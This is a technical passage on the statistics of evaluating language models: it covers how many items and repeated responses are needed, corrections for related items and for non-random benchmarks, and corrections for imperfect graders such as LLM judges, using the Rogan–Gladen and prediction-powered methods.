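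Repeating every question by default can increase the error. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, compared ways to divide a fixed number of calls on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. Differences between items accounted for about 80 per cent of the variance. Asking every question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a planned allocation, which added items until none were left and then varied the wording of the prompt. If the other 20 per cent of the variance were all generation noise, using the calls on a third as many items would multiply the error by √2.6, or about 1.6. Ratios above 1.6 must have some other cause, perhaps the varied prompts.

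### Estimating V and W from a pilot

The formula for K requires V and W, which an evaluator can estimate by running some items at least twice. Let a_i be the average of the K grades on item i. The estimates are

W ≈ average of a_i(1 − a_i) × K/(K − 1)

V ≈ sample variance of the a_i − W/K

The factor K/(K − 1) is needed because a few grades lie closer to their own average than to the true pass rate. The subtraction in the estimate of V removes the generation noise left in the item averages. With two responses per item, the estimate of W is half the share of items on which the two responses get different grades.

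Suppose a pilot has 100 items with two responses to each. The model passes both times on 50 items, fails both times on 30 and gets mixed results on 20. W is about 0.10, and the sample variance of the item averages is about 0.192. Subtracting W/2 from that variance gives a V of about 0.142. If an item costs 200 times as much as a response, the best K is √(200 × 0.10/0.142), or about 12.

Skipping the subtraction would have overstated V by 35 per cent, and adding items to the pilot wouldn't reduce the error, because the bias is the same on average for every item. When Wang estimated the between-item variance of the difference between two models using five responses per item, the uncorrected estimate was typically off by about 70 per cent, even with 2,000 items.

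Another shortcut is to run the whole benchmark K times and estimate the generation noise from the spread of the K scores. This estimate is imprecise because it uses only K numbers. In Wang's example of 100 items and five runs, its variance is about 500 times that of the estimate computed from each item's own grades.

Recommendations differ on how many responses per item a pilot needs. Miller estimates V and W from earlier data with K much larger than 1, while Zhou and colleagues recommend two or three runs. So few runs give only rough estimates. In Zhou and colleagues' results, two runs on each of the 99 problems gave a 95 per cent interval for 1 + W/V with a median width of 0.54, although W/V was typically only 0.34. This imprecision hardly matters for choosing K. In the $20 example, an evaluator who underestimates W/V by half would choose 14 responses instead of 20 and pay about 1 per cent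 more. The estimate of V can be negative when the true value is near zero, which indicates only that differences between items are small.

### Noise in one score and noise in a difference

Wang's study, first released in December 2025 and since revised, compared generation noise with the noise from the choice of items across many pairs of models and many benchmarks, and found that generation noise is usually larger. This finding concerns paired comparisons, in which the evaluator subtracts two models' grades on the same items, so it need not contradict the seemingly opposite result from Zhou and colleagues.

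When one model's score is subtracted from another's, the difficulty that both models share cancels, but their generation noise adds up. Suppose each model has a between-item variance of V = 0.19 and a within-item variance of W = 0.05, close to what several of the LeetCode models had, and the correlation between their pass rates is 0.9. The difference then has a between-item variance of 2 × 0.19 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.038 and a within-item variance of 2 × 0.05 = 0.10. Generation is therefore the main source of noise in the difference, even though items are the main source in each score.

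Wang illustrates the gains with two models that score near 50 per cent on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If each model answers each problem once and their scores are treated as independent, the difference between them has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. Averaging many responses per problem reduces this to 4, as does comparing single responses problem by problem. Doing both reduces it to between 1 and 2. In paired comparisons on 500 problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH, the standard error due to the choice of problems was usually less than half that due to randomness in the responses. It was about a sixth for two versions of a model trained from the same starting point and tested on software-repair tasks.

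These ratios don't apply when an evaluator reports a single model's accuracy, but another finding from the study is more useful there. Wang found that, for groups of models with similar accuracy p, the distribution Beta(p, 1 − p) fits the pass rates well. Its variance, V, is p(1 − p)/2, which leaves the same amount for W. Repetition can therefore at most halve the variance of one model's score. The HumanEval figures for separate tests agree with this, since a fall from about 6 points to about 4 roughly halves the variance.

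Without a pilot, W/V = 1 is therefore a reasonable guess for pass-or-fail benchmarks, between the value of 2 for evenly spread pass rates and about a third for the LeetCode problems. Wang reports that the pattern does not hold on multiple-choice tests when models are close to guessing. If a model guesses blindly among four options, its pass rate is a quarter on every item, so V is zero and a repeated answer improves the estimate as much as a new item does.

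### Why a lower temperature is a poor remedy

Lowering the temperature makes responses more consistent without requiring repeated answers, but Miller warns against it, partly because it can change the accuracy being measured. Even when the average stays the same, lowering the temperature may only move variance from W to V, which repeated answers don't reduce.

If true-or-false items have pass rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, setting the temperature to zero turns every pass rate above one half into 1 and every other into 0. W falls from 1/6 to zero, but V rises from 1/12 to 1/4. With one response per item, the variance of the score does not change. With many responses per item, 100 items give a standard error of 2.9 points at the original temperature and at least 5.0 points at temperature zero. If the pass rates instead run from one third to 1, moving to temperature zero raises V about fivefold.

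Wang found a similar tradeoff in paired comparisons on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs. Generation noise made up most of the total noise at a temperature of 0.8, and item noise made up most of it at 0.2, but the total was about the same at both temperatures.

When the answer is a single token, one of the pieces from which the model builds its text, the evaluator can remove W without changing the temperature by using the probability that the model gives to the correct token as the item's grade. This probability equals the pass rate, so reading it once is as precise as averaging unlimited responses. Miller recommends this method where it is available, but it doesn't work when the model reasons in text before answering.

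Setting the temperature to zero doesn't reliably remove W. Indeed's engineers attribute different outputs for identical input to hardware, the grouping of requests into batches and the behaviour of the provider's interface. They ran five small language models, each with two prompting styles, five times at temperature zero on multiple-choice questions in mathematics and biology. For one model, differences between runs accounted for nearly all the variance in the difference between the two styles on the mathematics questions. However, an intermediary service chose the provider for each request, so switching between providers may have caused some of the variation. Evaluators can check whether W is negligible on their own system by collecting two responses to each of a few dozen items.

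Fixing the random seed can make a run repeatable, but the score still depends on one random draw of responses and is no closer to the true accuracy. Wang calls the approach brittle because it works only on exactly the same model.

### Majority votes and repeated attempts

Some evaluators combine the K responses to each item, for example by taking the majority answer, instead of averaging their grades. This measures the accuracy of the combined answer rather than that of a single response. If a response to a two-option question is right with probability 0.7, the majority of three is right with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784. Indeed simulated using majority answers to estimate the accuracy of a single response, which was 70 per cent. With 200 inputs, the nominal 95 per cent interval contained that value in 6.7 per cent of trials with three votes and in none with five.

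Voting lowers accuracy on items where the model is usually wrong in the same way. If each response to such an item is correct with probability 0.4, the majority of three is correct with probability 0.352. Voting also reduces the number of items needed much less than averaging does, because each vote still produces a single pass or fail. With two-option items and evenly spread pass rates, estimating accuracy within three points takes 1,068 items for either a three-way vote or a single response. Averaging the three grades takes 593 items, but it measures the accuracy of a single response.

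Another common measure, pass@k, counts an item as passed if at least one of k responses passes. An item with pass rate p is counted as passed with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a pass rate of 10 per cent becomes 65 per cent with ten attempts. Wang gives an example where this reverses a ranking. One model has a pass rate of 10 per cent on every item. Another always passes half the items and never passes the rest, so its average accuracy is higher, at 50 per cent. With enough attempts and a reliable way to recognise a correct answer, the first model solves every item, while the second still solves half.

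Either measure is the right one if people will use the model that way, for example by generating many proofs and keeping one that a proof checker accepts. The sample-size formulas still apply if each item gets one combined grade and p stands for the accuracy of the whole procedure. With a vote over three responses, repeating the measurement to reduce generation noise then means collecting three more responses and voting again.

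## Correcting for items that are related or not randomly drawn

Different items can be related, just as repeated responses to one item are. A reading test asks several questions about one passage, and a coding test may take dozens of tasks from one repository (a software project's code). Other benchmarks fill one template with different details or translate one question into ten languages. A model that misunderstands a passage is likely to fail several of the questions about it.

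Both sample-size formulas assume independent grades, so neither allows for the covariance between related ones.

The problem affects generalized accuracy. For benchmark accuracy, fresh responses to different items are still independent, so the earlier formulas need no correction.

### The design effect

Suppose the n items come in groups of m. Each grade has variance v, two grades from the same group have correlation ρ, and grades from different groups are independent. If ρ is 1, the model passes or fails each group as a whole. If ρ is 0, the grouping makes no difference. The sum of a group's grades has m variances of v and m(m − 1) covariances of ρv, so

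variance of a group's sum = mv + m(m − 1)ρv = mv(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Adding up the n/m groups and dividing by n² gives

variance of the score = (v/n) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ is the design effect, which the survey statistician Leslie Kish described in 1965. Dividing n by it gives the effective number of items, which is how many independent items would give the same standard error. When groups differ in size, their average size is a reasonable value for m, according to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*. The formula also applies to repeated responses to the same item, where each item is a group and ρ = V/(V + W).

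Even a weak correlation matters if the groups are large. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that with ρ = 0.1 the design effect is 1.9 for groups of 10 and 3.4 for groups of 25. If a benchmark has 500 tasks from 12 repositories and ρ is 0.05, the design effect is about 3, so the 500 tasks give about as much precision as 165 independent ones.

The evaluator multiplies the number of items given by the normal formula by the design effect. With ρ = 0.1 and an accuracy of 50 per cent, a margin of five points requires 730 items in 73 groups of ten, instead of 385 independent items. Adding questions to existing groups helps less and less, because the effective number of items can't exceed the number of groups divided by ρ. If a new passage costs c_g and each question about it costs c_q, the cheapest group size is √((1 − ρ)c_g/(ρc_q)). With ρ = 0.3 and a passage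 that costs ten times as much as a question, the cheapest size is about five questions per passage.

### The clustered standard error

After the test, the evaluator can calculate the standard error without estimating ρ. The evaluator subtracts the score from every grade, adds up the results within each group, squares each group's total, adds the squares, takes the square root of the sum and divides by n.

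Suppose a model answers four questions on each of five passages and gets 4, 4, 3, 1 and 0 right. Its score is 12 out of 20, or 60 per cent, an average of 2.4 correct answers per passage. The passages differ from that average by 1.6, 1.6, 0.6, −1.4 and −2.4, and the squares of these differences add up to 13.2. The clustered standard error is √13.2/20, or 18.2 percentage points. The textbook formula, which treats the questions as independent, gives √(0.24/20), or 11.0 points. The clustered variance is 2.75 times as large, so the 20 questions estimate the model's accuracy about as precisely as seven independent ones would.

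Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks, both with and without a correction for related items. DROP and RACE-H test reading comprehension, and MGSM consists of school mathematics problems in several languages. The effective number of independent items is the actual number divided by the square of the ratio of the corrected standard error to the uncorrected one.

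| Benchmark | Items | Groups | Clustered error ÷ simple error | Effective items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |

DROP has almost three times as many items as RACE-H but gives a less precise estimate. It has about 16 questions per passage, compared with three or four for RACE-H. The ratios also imply a much higher correlation between questions on the same passage, roughly 0.5 for DROP and 0.1 for RACE-H.

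Templates can have an equally large effect. In *DiagnosticIQ*, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested models on 5,180 industrial maintenance questions that a program generated from 118 expert rules. Confidence intervals based on rules were 3.2 times as wide as those based on individual questions, which implies about 500 effective items. De Silva and colleagues give a lower figure, about 130, based on an estimated correlation of 0.896 within rules. With a correlation that high, a model would get a rule's questions either all right or all wrong for nearly every rule, but this happened in only 7.3 per cent of rule-model pairs. The reported spread of accuracy between rules implies a correlation of about 0.24, which fits the figure of 500 much better.

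The correction makes no difference when almost every item is its own group. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people write prompts and choose between two models' answers, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a median ratio of 1.000, because people rarely submit the same prompt.

A benchmark also has no single effective number of items, because ρ depends on the model and on what the evaluator estimates. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) describes a set of documents in which the same 1,000 rows were worth about 217 independent rows for a statement about the median and about 621 for a statement about the 95th percentile.

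A pilot to estimate the correlation within groups has to include whole groups, as Miller recommends. But when the number of items is fixed, spreading them across groups gives a more precise estimate of accuracy. One randomly chosen translation of each MGSM problem gives 250 independent items, whereas all ten translations of 25 problems give only about as much precision as 71 independent items.

### Applying Hoeffding's inequality to groups

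An evaluator can apply Hoeffding's inequality to group averages in the same way as to the averages of repeated responses. If all groups are the same size, the number of groups replaces n in the formula. A margin of five points at 95 per cent confidence then requires 738 groups, or 7,380 items in groups of ten. If group sizes differ, the formula uses n²/Σm_g² instead, where n is the total number of items and m_g is the number in group g. This value is always smaller than the number of groups.

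This guarantee requires many groups because it allows for ρ = 1, where extra questions in a group add no information. An evaluator who knows that ρ is at most 0.1 can instead use Bernstein's inequality, which needs 190 groups of ten, compared with 73 for the normal formula.

Hoeffding's formula can give too small a margin when items are related. At 50 per cent accuracy and 95 per cent confidence, it requires 1.92 times as many items as the normal formula, so in practice that number is too small once the design effect exceeds about 1.92. Groups of ten exceed this when ρ is just above 0.1. The table gives 95 per cent margins in percentage points for the three benchmarks, using Miller's clustered standard errors. The last column assumes groups of equal size, so the true margins for unequal groups are wider.

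| Benchmark | Hoeffding, counting items | Normal, clustered error | Hoeffding, counting groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 1.4 | 2.6 | 5.6 |
| RACE-H | 2.3 | 1.0 | 4.2 |
| MGSM | 2.7 | 3.2 | 8.6 |

Hoeffding's margin is still wider than necessary on RACE-H, where the correlation between items is weak, even though the margin assumes the items are independent. On DROP, Hoeffding's margin of 1.4 points is about one clustered standard error, so the estimate would be within 1.4 points of the true accuracy only about 70 per cent of the time.

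Related items also weaken the evidence from tests that find no failures. If a model passes 300 independent items, the upper limit on its failure rate is 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. If the items come from 30 templates, the guaranteed limit is 9.5 per cent, because the model may fail all or none of a template's items. Assuming ρ = 0.1 would reduce the limit to about 1.9 per cent, but a test without failures provides no data for estimating ρ. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* also warns that putting an effective number of items into a binomial formula is only a rough approximation.

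### When there are few groups

The clustered standard error is an estimate whose precision depends on the number of groups. With G groups of equal size, its square is on average only (G − 1)/G of the true variance, because group totals lie closer to the observed score than to the true accuracy. In the example with five passages, correcting this bias raises the standard error from 18.2 to 20.3 points. Five groups also give a poor estimate of the spread, so the multiplier should be 2.78, from the t-distribution, instead of 1.96. The resulting interval runs from 4 per cent to beyond 100.

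Without these corrections, a nominal 95 per cent interval contains the true accuracy about 85 per cent of the time with five groups, 90 per cent with ten and 94 per cent with fifty, even if the group averages are normally distributed. This agrees with a rule of thumb from the economists Colin Cameron and Douglas Miller, which *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites, that the method needs at least about 50 groups. Resampling whole groups, as *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) does with 136 families of four similar prompts, also needs enough groups.

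Bowyer and colleagues repeated their benchmark simulations with items in groups. For each benchmark they drew an overall accuracy θ, then a separate pass rate for each group from the distribution Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ)). These pass rates average θ, and a smaller d spreads them further apart. On the small benchmarks, intervals from both the simple and the clustered standard error contained θ too rarely. The Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals, which assume independent items, don't fix this.

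Only a hierarchical Bayesian model, with one level for the overall accuracy and another for the groups, had the right coverage at all sizes. The method draws 10,000 pairs of θ and d from their priors and weights each pair by the probability it assigns to the observed number of passes in each group. It then resamples the values of θ according to these weights and takes the middle 95 per cent as the interval.

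The model assumes that groups are independent, that their pass rates follow a Beta distribution and that all items within a group have the same pass rate. Its prior for θ is uniform, and its prior for d is exponential with mean 1. The correlation within groups is 1/(1 + d), so the prior for d puts half its weight on correlations above 0.59. The measurements imply a correlation below 0.59 for each of Miller's three benchmarks.

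As in their simpler simulations, Bowyer and colleagues generated the data from the same model they used to analyse it. The method still performed well when they drew θ from other distributions or fixed it at 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95, but they didn't change the distribution of d. These checks therefore don't show how well the method works when the assumed correlation is badly wrong, which matters most with few groups. An evaluator with few groups should try several priors for d and report how much the interval changes.

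### One prompt shared by every item

The items in a test usually share the same instructions and format. If a particular wording lowers the model's accuracy by three points, running more items doesn't reduce that effect. Let U be the variance in accuracy across wordings. If the evaluator runs all the items with each of R randomly chosen wordings, the variance of the average score includes the term U/R, which doesn't depend on the number of items.

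Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025) studied this effect in *ReliableEval* by varying prompt details that don't change the meaning, such as the phrasing of the instructions, the order of the answer options and the symbols that label them. They tested five models on three benchmarks. To estimate how many versions of a prompt are needed, they ran a reference model with 100 versions and found the smallest number whose average had at least a 90 per cent probability of being within one point of the average of all 100. This number varied with both the model and the benchmark. The number for Llama-3.1-8B was a usable upper limit for the larger Llama-3.3-70B, so a pilot on a smaller model may be enough to choose the number of versions.

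In the published results for 15 combinations of model and benchmark, the variance U of the score between differently worded versions ranged from almost zero to 0.0051, which is a standard deviation of about seven points. For a margin of one point at 95 per cent confidence, the normal formula gives the number of versions needed as R = 1.96²U/0.01². That is 4 versions for a variance of 0.0001 and about 200 for a variance of 0.0051. With the larger variance and a single randomly chosen version, the margin is about 14 points even with unlimited items.

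The procedure can understate the largest numbers of versions needed because it measures the distance from an average of only 100 versions. Where 200 are needed, it would stop at about 67, since the average of 67 out of 100 versions is bound to be close to the average of all 100. The smallest variances may have little to do with wording. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Lior and colleagues changed the items in each version as well as its wording, drawing a new random 1,000 from about 4,000. At an accuracy of 40 per cent, drawing new items alone produces a variance of about 0.0002.

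Another remedy is to choose the wording and other settings at random for each item. *Instance-level Randomization* (2025) reports that this makes scores about as stable as earlier methods do, with less than half the computation. The effects of different wordings then partly cancel out across items, so adding items reduces this error too.

None of this is necessary if the evaluator wants the accuracy with one specified prompt, such as the one a product uses. The error arises when someone reports that accuracy as the model's accuracy in general. All the items can likewise share one grading model and grading prompt.

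### Items that are not a random sample

The corrections for groups still require the groups to be a random sample. Benchmark authors often choose items because the items are available or because existing models fail them, and some items may have appeared in a model's training data. The score is then a biased estimate of generalized accuracy, and the bias doesn't shrink as the test grows.

Filtering for difficulty shows how large this bias can be. Suppose a model's pass rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so its accuracy is 50 per cent, and a benchmark includes only the items it fails in one trial. When retested, its expected accuracy on those items is 33 per cent, whether there are a hundred or a million. Another model with an accuracy of 50 per cent, whose strengths are unrelated to the first model's, would still score 50 per cent on average and appear much better.

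Benchmark items that appear in a model's training data usually raise its score. If a model has an accuracy of 60 per cent on new items but has memorised the answers to a random tenth of the benchmark, its expected score is 64 per cent. With 385 items, the score is within five points of 60 per cent about two thirds of the time. With 9,604 items, it is almost never within one point of 60 per cent, because the larger test narrows the interval but leaves it centred near 64 per cent.

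Even a deliberate mix of topics can shift the score by more than the margin of error. In *DiagnosticIQ*, 58 per cent of the questions concern air-handling units. The best model scored 77.4 per cent when every question had equal weight and 73.5 per cent when each of the 16 equipment types had equal weight. The 3.9-point gap is about three times the average margin from the question-level intervals. An evaluator who knows the mix that users will face can remove this part of the bias by weighting the items to match it, but cannot get those weights from a sample-size formula.

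Even when the items weren't randomly drawn, the interval still describes accuracy on the benchmark itself, which doesn't depend on how the items were chosen. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) takes this approach by fixing a list of 150 tool-use tasks in advance and measuring how much scores on those tasks change between reruns and rewordings. An interval for benchmark accuracy needs only the within-item variance, so it can be very narrow. In *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test of models that interpret images and video, the standard deviation across three runs of one model was less than half a point on each of five tasks. The paper warns against using this figure to judge whether two models differ, because it leaves out the variation that comes from the choice of items.

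If a benchmark's creators could produce more items by the same process, including any filtering, the existing items may resemble a random sample of what that process yields. A clustered interval would then describe the model's accuracy on such items. This argument fails if the model scored higher because the existing items were in its training data, since it would not have seen the new ones.

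## Correcting for a grader that makes mistakes

The calculations so far treat every pass as a correct response and every fail as an incorrect one. Graders make mistakes, and running more items doesn't remove the resulting error, because the mistakes change the value that the score approaches.

Two probabilities describe a grader. Its sensitivity, q1, is the probability that it passes a correct response. Its specificity, q0, is the probability that it fails an incorrect one. Let θ be the model's true accuracy, the probability that its response to a new item really is correct. Correct responses that pass make up a share q1θ of all responses, and incorrect responses that pass make up (1 − q0)(1 − θ), so

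expected score = q1θ + (1 − q0)(1 − θ)

Suppose θ = 0.90, q1 = 0.90 and q0 = 0.80. Out of 1,000 responses, 900 are correct, and the grader passes 810 of them. It also passes 20 of the 100 incorrect ones. The expected score is therefore 83 per cent instead of 90.

Neither sample-size formula contains q1 or q0, so neither accounts for the grader's mistakes. The normal formula gives 385 items for a margin of three points at this accuracy. With this grader, the score from 385 items lands within three points of 90 per cent only about 2 per cent of the time. With Hoeffding's 2,050 items, it does so less than once in a million tests. Adding items also makes the Wald interval less likely to contain the true accuracy, because the interval narrows around 83 per cent instead of 90. It contains the true accuracy in just over half of tests with 100 items, but in only about 3 per cent of tests with 385.

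The expected score can be written as Jθ + (1 − q0), where J = q1 + q0 − 1 is called Youden's index. Here J is 0.7, so a true gap of ten points between two models shrinks to seven. A model that is always right scores 90 per cent, and one that is always wrong scores 20 per cent. The score is too low for models with accuracy above two thirds and too high for those below it. If J is zero, the grader passes correct and incorrect responses equally often, and the score carries no information about accuracy.

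A grader can have a small bias and still make many mistakes. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) describes a judge that wrongly accepted 8 answers and wrongly rejected 16. The 24 errors shifted the measured rate by only four percentage points because most cancelled out. How much the errors cancel depends on the mix of right and wrong answers, so the bias may differ for a better or worse system.

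### Where the mistakes come from

A wrong answer key makes the grader mark correct responses as wrong, which lowers q1. If 5 per cent of the keys are wrong, a perfect model scores 95 per cent. Running each item many times doesn't help, because the grader marks every correct response to an item as wrong if the item's key is wrong.

Strict string matching also lowers q1, for example by rejecting "one half" when the key is "0.5". *ATLAS* (2025), a benchmark of difficult science questions, argues for using language models as graders partly because conventional metrics cannot capture the meaning of open-ended answers. Formatting can have a very large effect. In the multiple-choice experiment in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, one version of the prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off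 before reaching an answer. Messing excluded that version; counting the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from 2.7 to 70 per cent.

Unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and check its output, tend to have the opposite fault. They pass programs that are right on the tested inputs but wrong on others, which lowers q0.

Language-model judges make both systematic and random errors. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that early judges often changed which of two answers they preferred when the order changed, and that padding an answer with repeated material could make them favour it. As an example of random error, *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini reversed 8 per cent of its verdicts at a temperature of 1. Asking a judge several times averages out random reversals but does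 not remove a consistent preference for long answers.

Small grader error rates matter most for models that are nearly always right. If a model is 99 per cent accurate and the grader wrongly fails 1 per cent of its correct responses, about half of the recorded failures are the grader's mistakes.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for medical screening, where an imperfect test makes a disease look more or less common than it is. Solving the equation for the expected score gives the same correction for a benchmark:

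corrected accuracy = (s + q0 − 1) / J

where s is the score. In the example, (0.83 + 0.80 − 1)/0.7 = 0.90.

Dividing by J also magnifies the random error in the score. If P is the expected score and the grades are independent, the corrected accuracy has variance P(1 − P)/(nJ²), so a margin of ε requires

n ≥ z²P(1 − P) / (J²ε²)

With P = 0.83, a margin of three points at 95 per cent confidence requires about 1,230 items, compared with 385 for a perfect grader. Part of the increase comes from P being closer to one half than θ is, and the rest comes from dividing by J² = 0.49. The correction also works with Hoeffding's inequality if the evaluator uses Jε as the margin for the score, which raises the number of items from 2,050 to 4,183. If items are related or responses are repeated, the evaluator replaces P(1 − P)/n with a squared standard error that accounts for this.

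### Estimating the grader's error rates

These numbers assume that the evaluator knows q1 and q0. In practice, the evaluator has to estimate them from a calibration set of responses that people have labeled, m1 as correct and m0 as incorrect. The evaluator estimates q1 as the share of the m1 correct responses that the grader passes, and q0 as the share of the m0 incorrect responses that it fails.

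If the estimate of q1 is too high by a small amount d, the corrected accuracy is too low by about θd/J. If the estimate of q0 is too high by d, the corrected accuracy is too high by about (1 − θ)d/J. Squaring these effects and using the binomial variances of the two estimates adds the following to the variance of the corrected accuracy:

[θ²q1(1 − q1)/m1 + (1 − θ)²q0(1 − q0)/m0] / J²

The number of benchmark items, n, doesn't appear in this part, so running more items doesn't change it. With 100 labels of each kind and 1,230 items, the margin in the example is 8.2 points. An unlimited number of items would reduce it only to 7.6.

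In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) build a confidence interval from both parts of the variance. They first add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each calibration count, and about two of each to the benchmark grades. Without this step, if a judge made no mistakes on a small calibration set, its error rates would appear to have no uncertainty, as with the Wald interval after a perfect score. In simulations with 1,000 items, 200 labels, q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.7, their 95 per cent interval contained the true accuracy close to 95 per cent of the time at all 21 accuracies they tried. The uncorrected interval almost never contained it, except near the accuracy where the two kinds of mistake cancel.

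The labels don't have to be split equally. When a model is usually right, its corrected accuracy depends much more on q1 than on q0, so most of the labels should go to correct responses. For judges with low error rates, Lee and colleagues derive the approximate rule

m0/m1 = (1/s − 1) × √((1 − q0)/(1 − q1))

In the example, the rule puts about 155 of 200 labels on correct responses and 45 on incorrect ones. With unlimited items, the margin falls from 7.6 points to 6.3, close to the 6.1 that the best possible split would give. Since the rule requires q1 and q0, Lee and colleagues start with a pilot of about ten labels of each kind. Evaluators can choose the split only if they already have responses whose correctness they know or can guess.

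All these calculations treat the human labels as correct, which is optimistic. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the labelling form showed people the judge's verdict, which can bias their labels towards it and make the judge look more accurate than it is. Hiding the verdict avoids this problem, but people still miss errors. In *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), two people separately checked the same 80 conversations with an ordering agent. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, but both flagged only 8 of the same conversations.

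### Whether the judge saves any labels

In the example, the Rogan–Gladen correction wastes human effort. Even with unlimited items, it needs about 845 human labels on randomly chosen responses to reach a margin of three points. People could reach the same margin without a judge by grading 385 responses and reporting the average.

Lee and colleagues work out when the correction needs fewer labels than human grading alone. If q1 and q0 are equal, both must be above about 85 per cent when the evaluated model's accuracy is 50 per cent, and above about 93 per cent when it is 90 per cent. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena comparisons, treating people's votes as correct, and none was good enough. GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, was good enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

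The correction does poorly partly because it uses the labels only to measure the judge. If the labelled responses are a random sample of those under test, the labels also measure the model's accuracy directly. A family of methods called prediction-powered inference uses this information. For random labels, these methods and the Rogan–Gladen correction all fit one formula:

estimate = human average + w × (judge's average on the other responses − judge's average on the labelled ones)

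The term in brackets shows whether, by the judge's grades, the labelled sample contains easier or harder responses than the rest. The weight w sets the size of the adjustment for this difference. Human grading alone has w = 0, and the basic prediction-powered method has w = 1. The Rogan–Gladen correction has w = 1/J, which is 1.43 in the example and grows without limit as the judge gets worse. PPI++, a tuned version of the prediction-powered method, uses the w that minimises the variance. That w is about 0.45 here and moves towards 0 when the judge is poor.

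The table gives the approximate number of labels needed for a margin of three points at 95 per cent confidence, assuming an accuracy of 0.9 and unlimited judge-graded items.

| Method | q1 = 0.90, q0 = 0.80 | q1 = q0 = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Human grading alone | 385 | 385 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 845 | 251 |
| Basic prediction-powered | 449 | 207 |
| Tuned prediction-powered | 265 | 152 |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this order holds generally in large samples. The basic prediction-powered method has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect, and for pass-or-fail grades no standard method has a smaller variance than the tuned version. In the paper's simulations with q1 = q0 = 0.6, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the tuned ones.

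They also tested the methods on human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. With labels for a random tenth of the votes, the 90 per cent Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 percentage points wide, so they ruled out almost nothing. The tuned intervals were 27 to 30 points wide and had about the right coverage. However, the normal formula would give an interval about 24 to 26 points wide using only the 41 to 49 human labels in each comparison. The judges, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, were too weak to save any labels.

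Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that when the judge is no better than the model it grades, even the best correction can at most halve the number of human labels needed. The table is consistent with this result. The weaker judge grades 89 per cent of responses correctly, slightly below the model's own accuracy of 90 per cent, and saves 31 per cent of the labels. The stronger judge grades 95 per cent correctly and saves 61 per cent. This limit is serious for evaluators of the most capable models, who may have no better model to use as a judge.

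When labels are very scarce, another option is to rule out implausible values of q1 and q0. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the accuracy and both error rates together, but restrict the error rates to ranges calculated from the labelled responses. This adds some bias but reduces the variance. It reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9 per cent, and by up to about 30 per cent when they also grouped responses by the judge's confidence. These are best cases, so the method can improve an estimate made from few labels but is not a substitute for collecting more.

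### Reusing one calibration

One advantage of the Rogan–Gladen correction over prediction-powered methods is that the calibration set can have a different accuracy from the benchmark. Suppose the evaluator measured the judge from the example on an older collection in which half the responses were correct. The judge's average there is 55 per cent, five points too high. The basic prediction-powered method subtracts those five points from the new score of 83 and reports 78, further from the true 90 than the raw score. The tuned version reports about 70. The Rogan–Gladen correction still gives 90, because it takes only q1 and q0 from the calibration set, and these are the same in both collections. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason. The efficiency results of Chen and colleagues assume that the labels are a random sample of the responses under test.

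The advantage disappears if q1 and q0 change as well. Suppose a second model also has an accuracy of 90 per cent, but its unusual style leads the judge to pass only 80 per cent of its correct responses. It scores 74 per cent. Correcting that score with the first model's q1 gives 77 per cent, so two equally accurate models appear to be 13 points apart, compared with nine points without the correction.

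*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports larger errors of this kind in real data. On the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, the raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The Rogan–Gladen correction with one shared calibration put it 33 points behind (95 per cent interval 19 to 49). The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's responses but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Tuned prediction-powered estimates, with separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at about 15 points, and the interval excluded the true value.

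Fiedler recommends estimating J for each model and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. An interval that excludes zero is a reason not to share the calibration, but sharing can still mislead when the interval includes zero. On the mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie. The check also requires labelled responses from every model, so sharing the calibration saves much less labelling.

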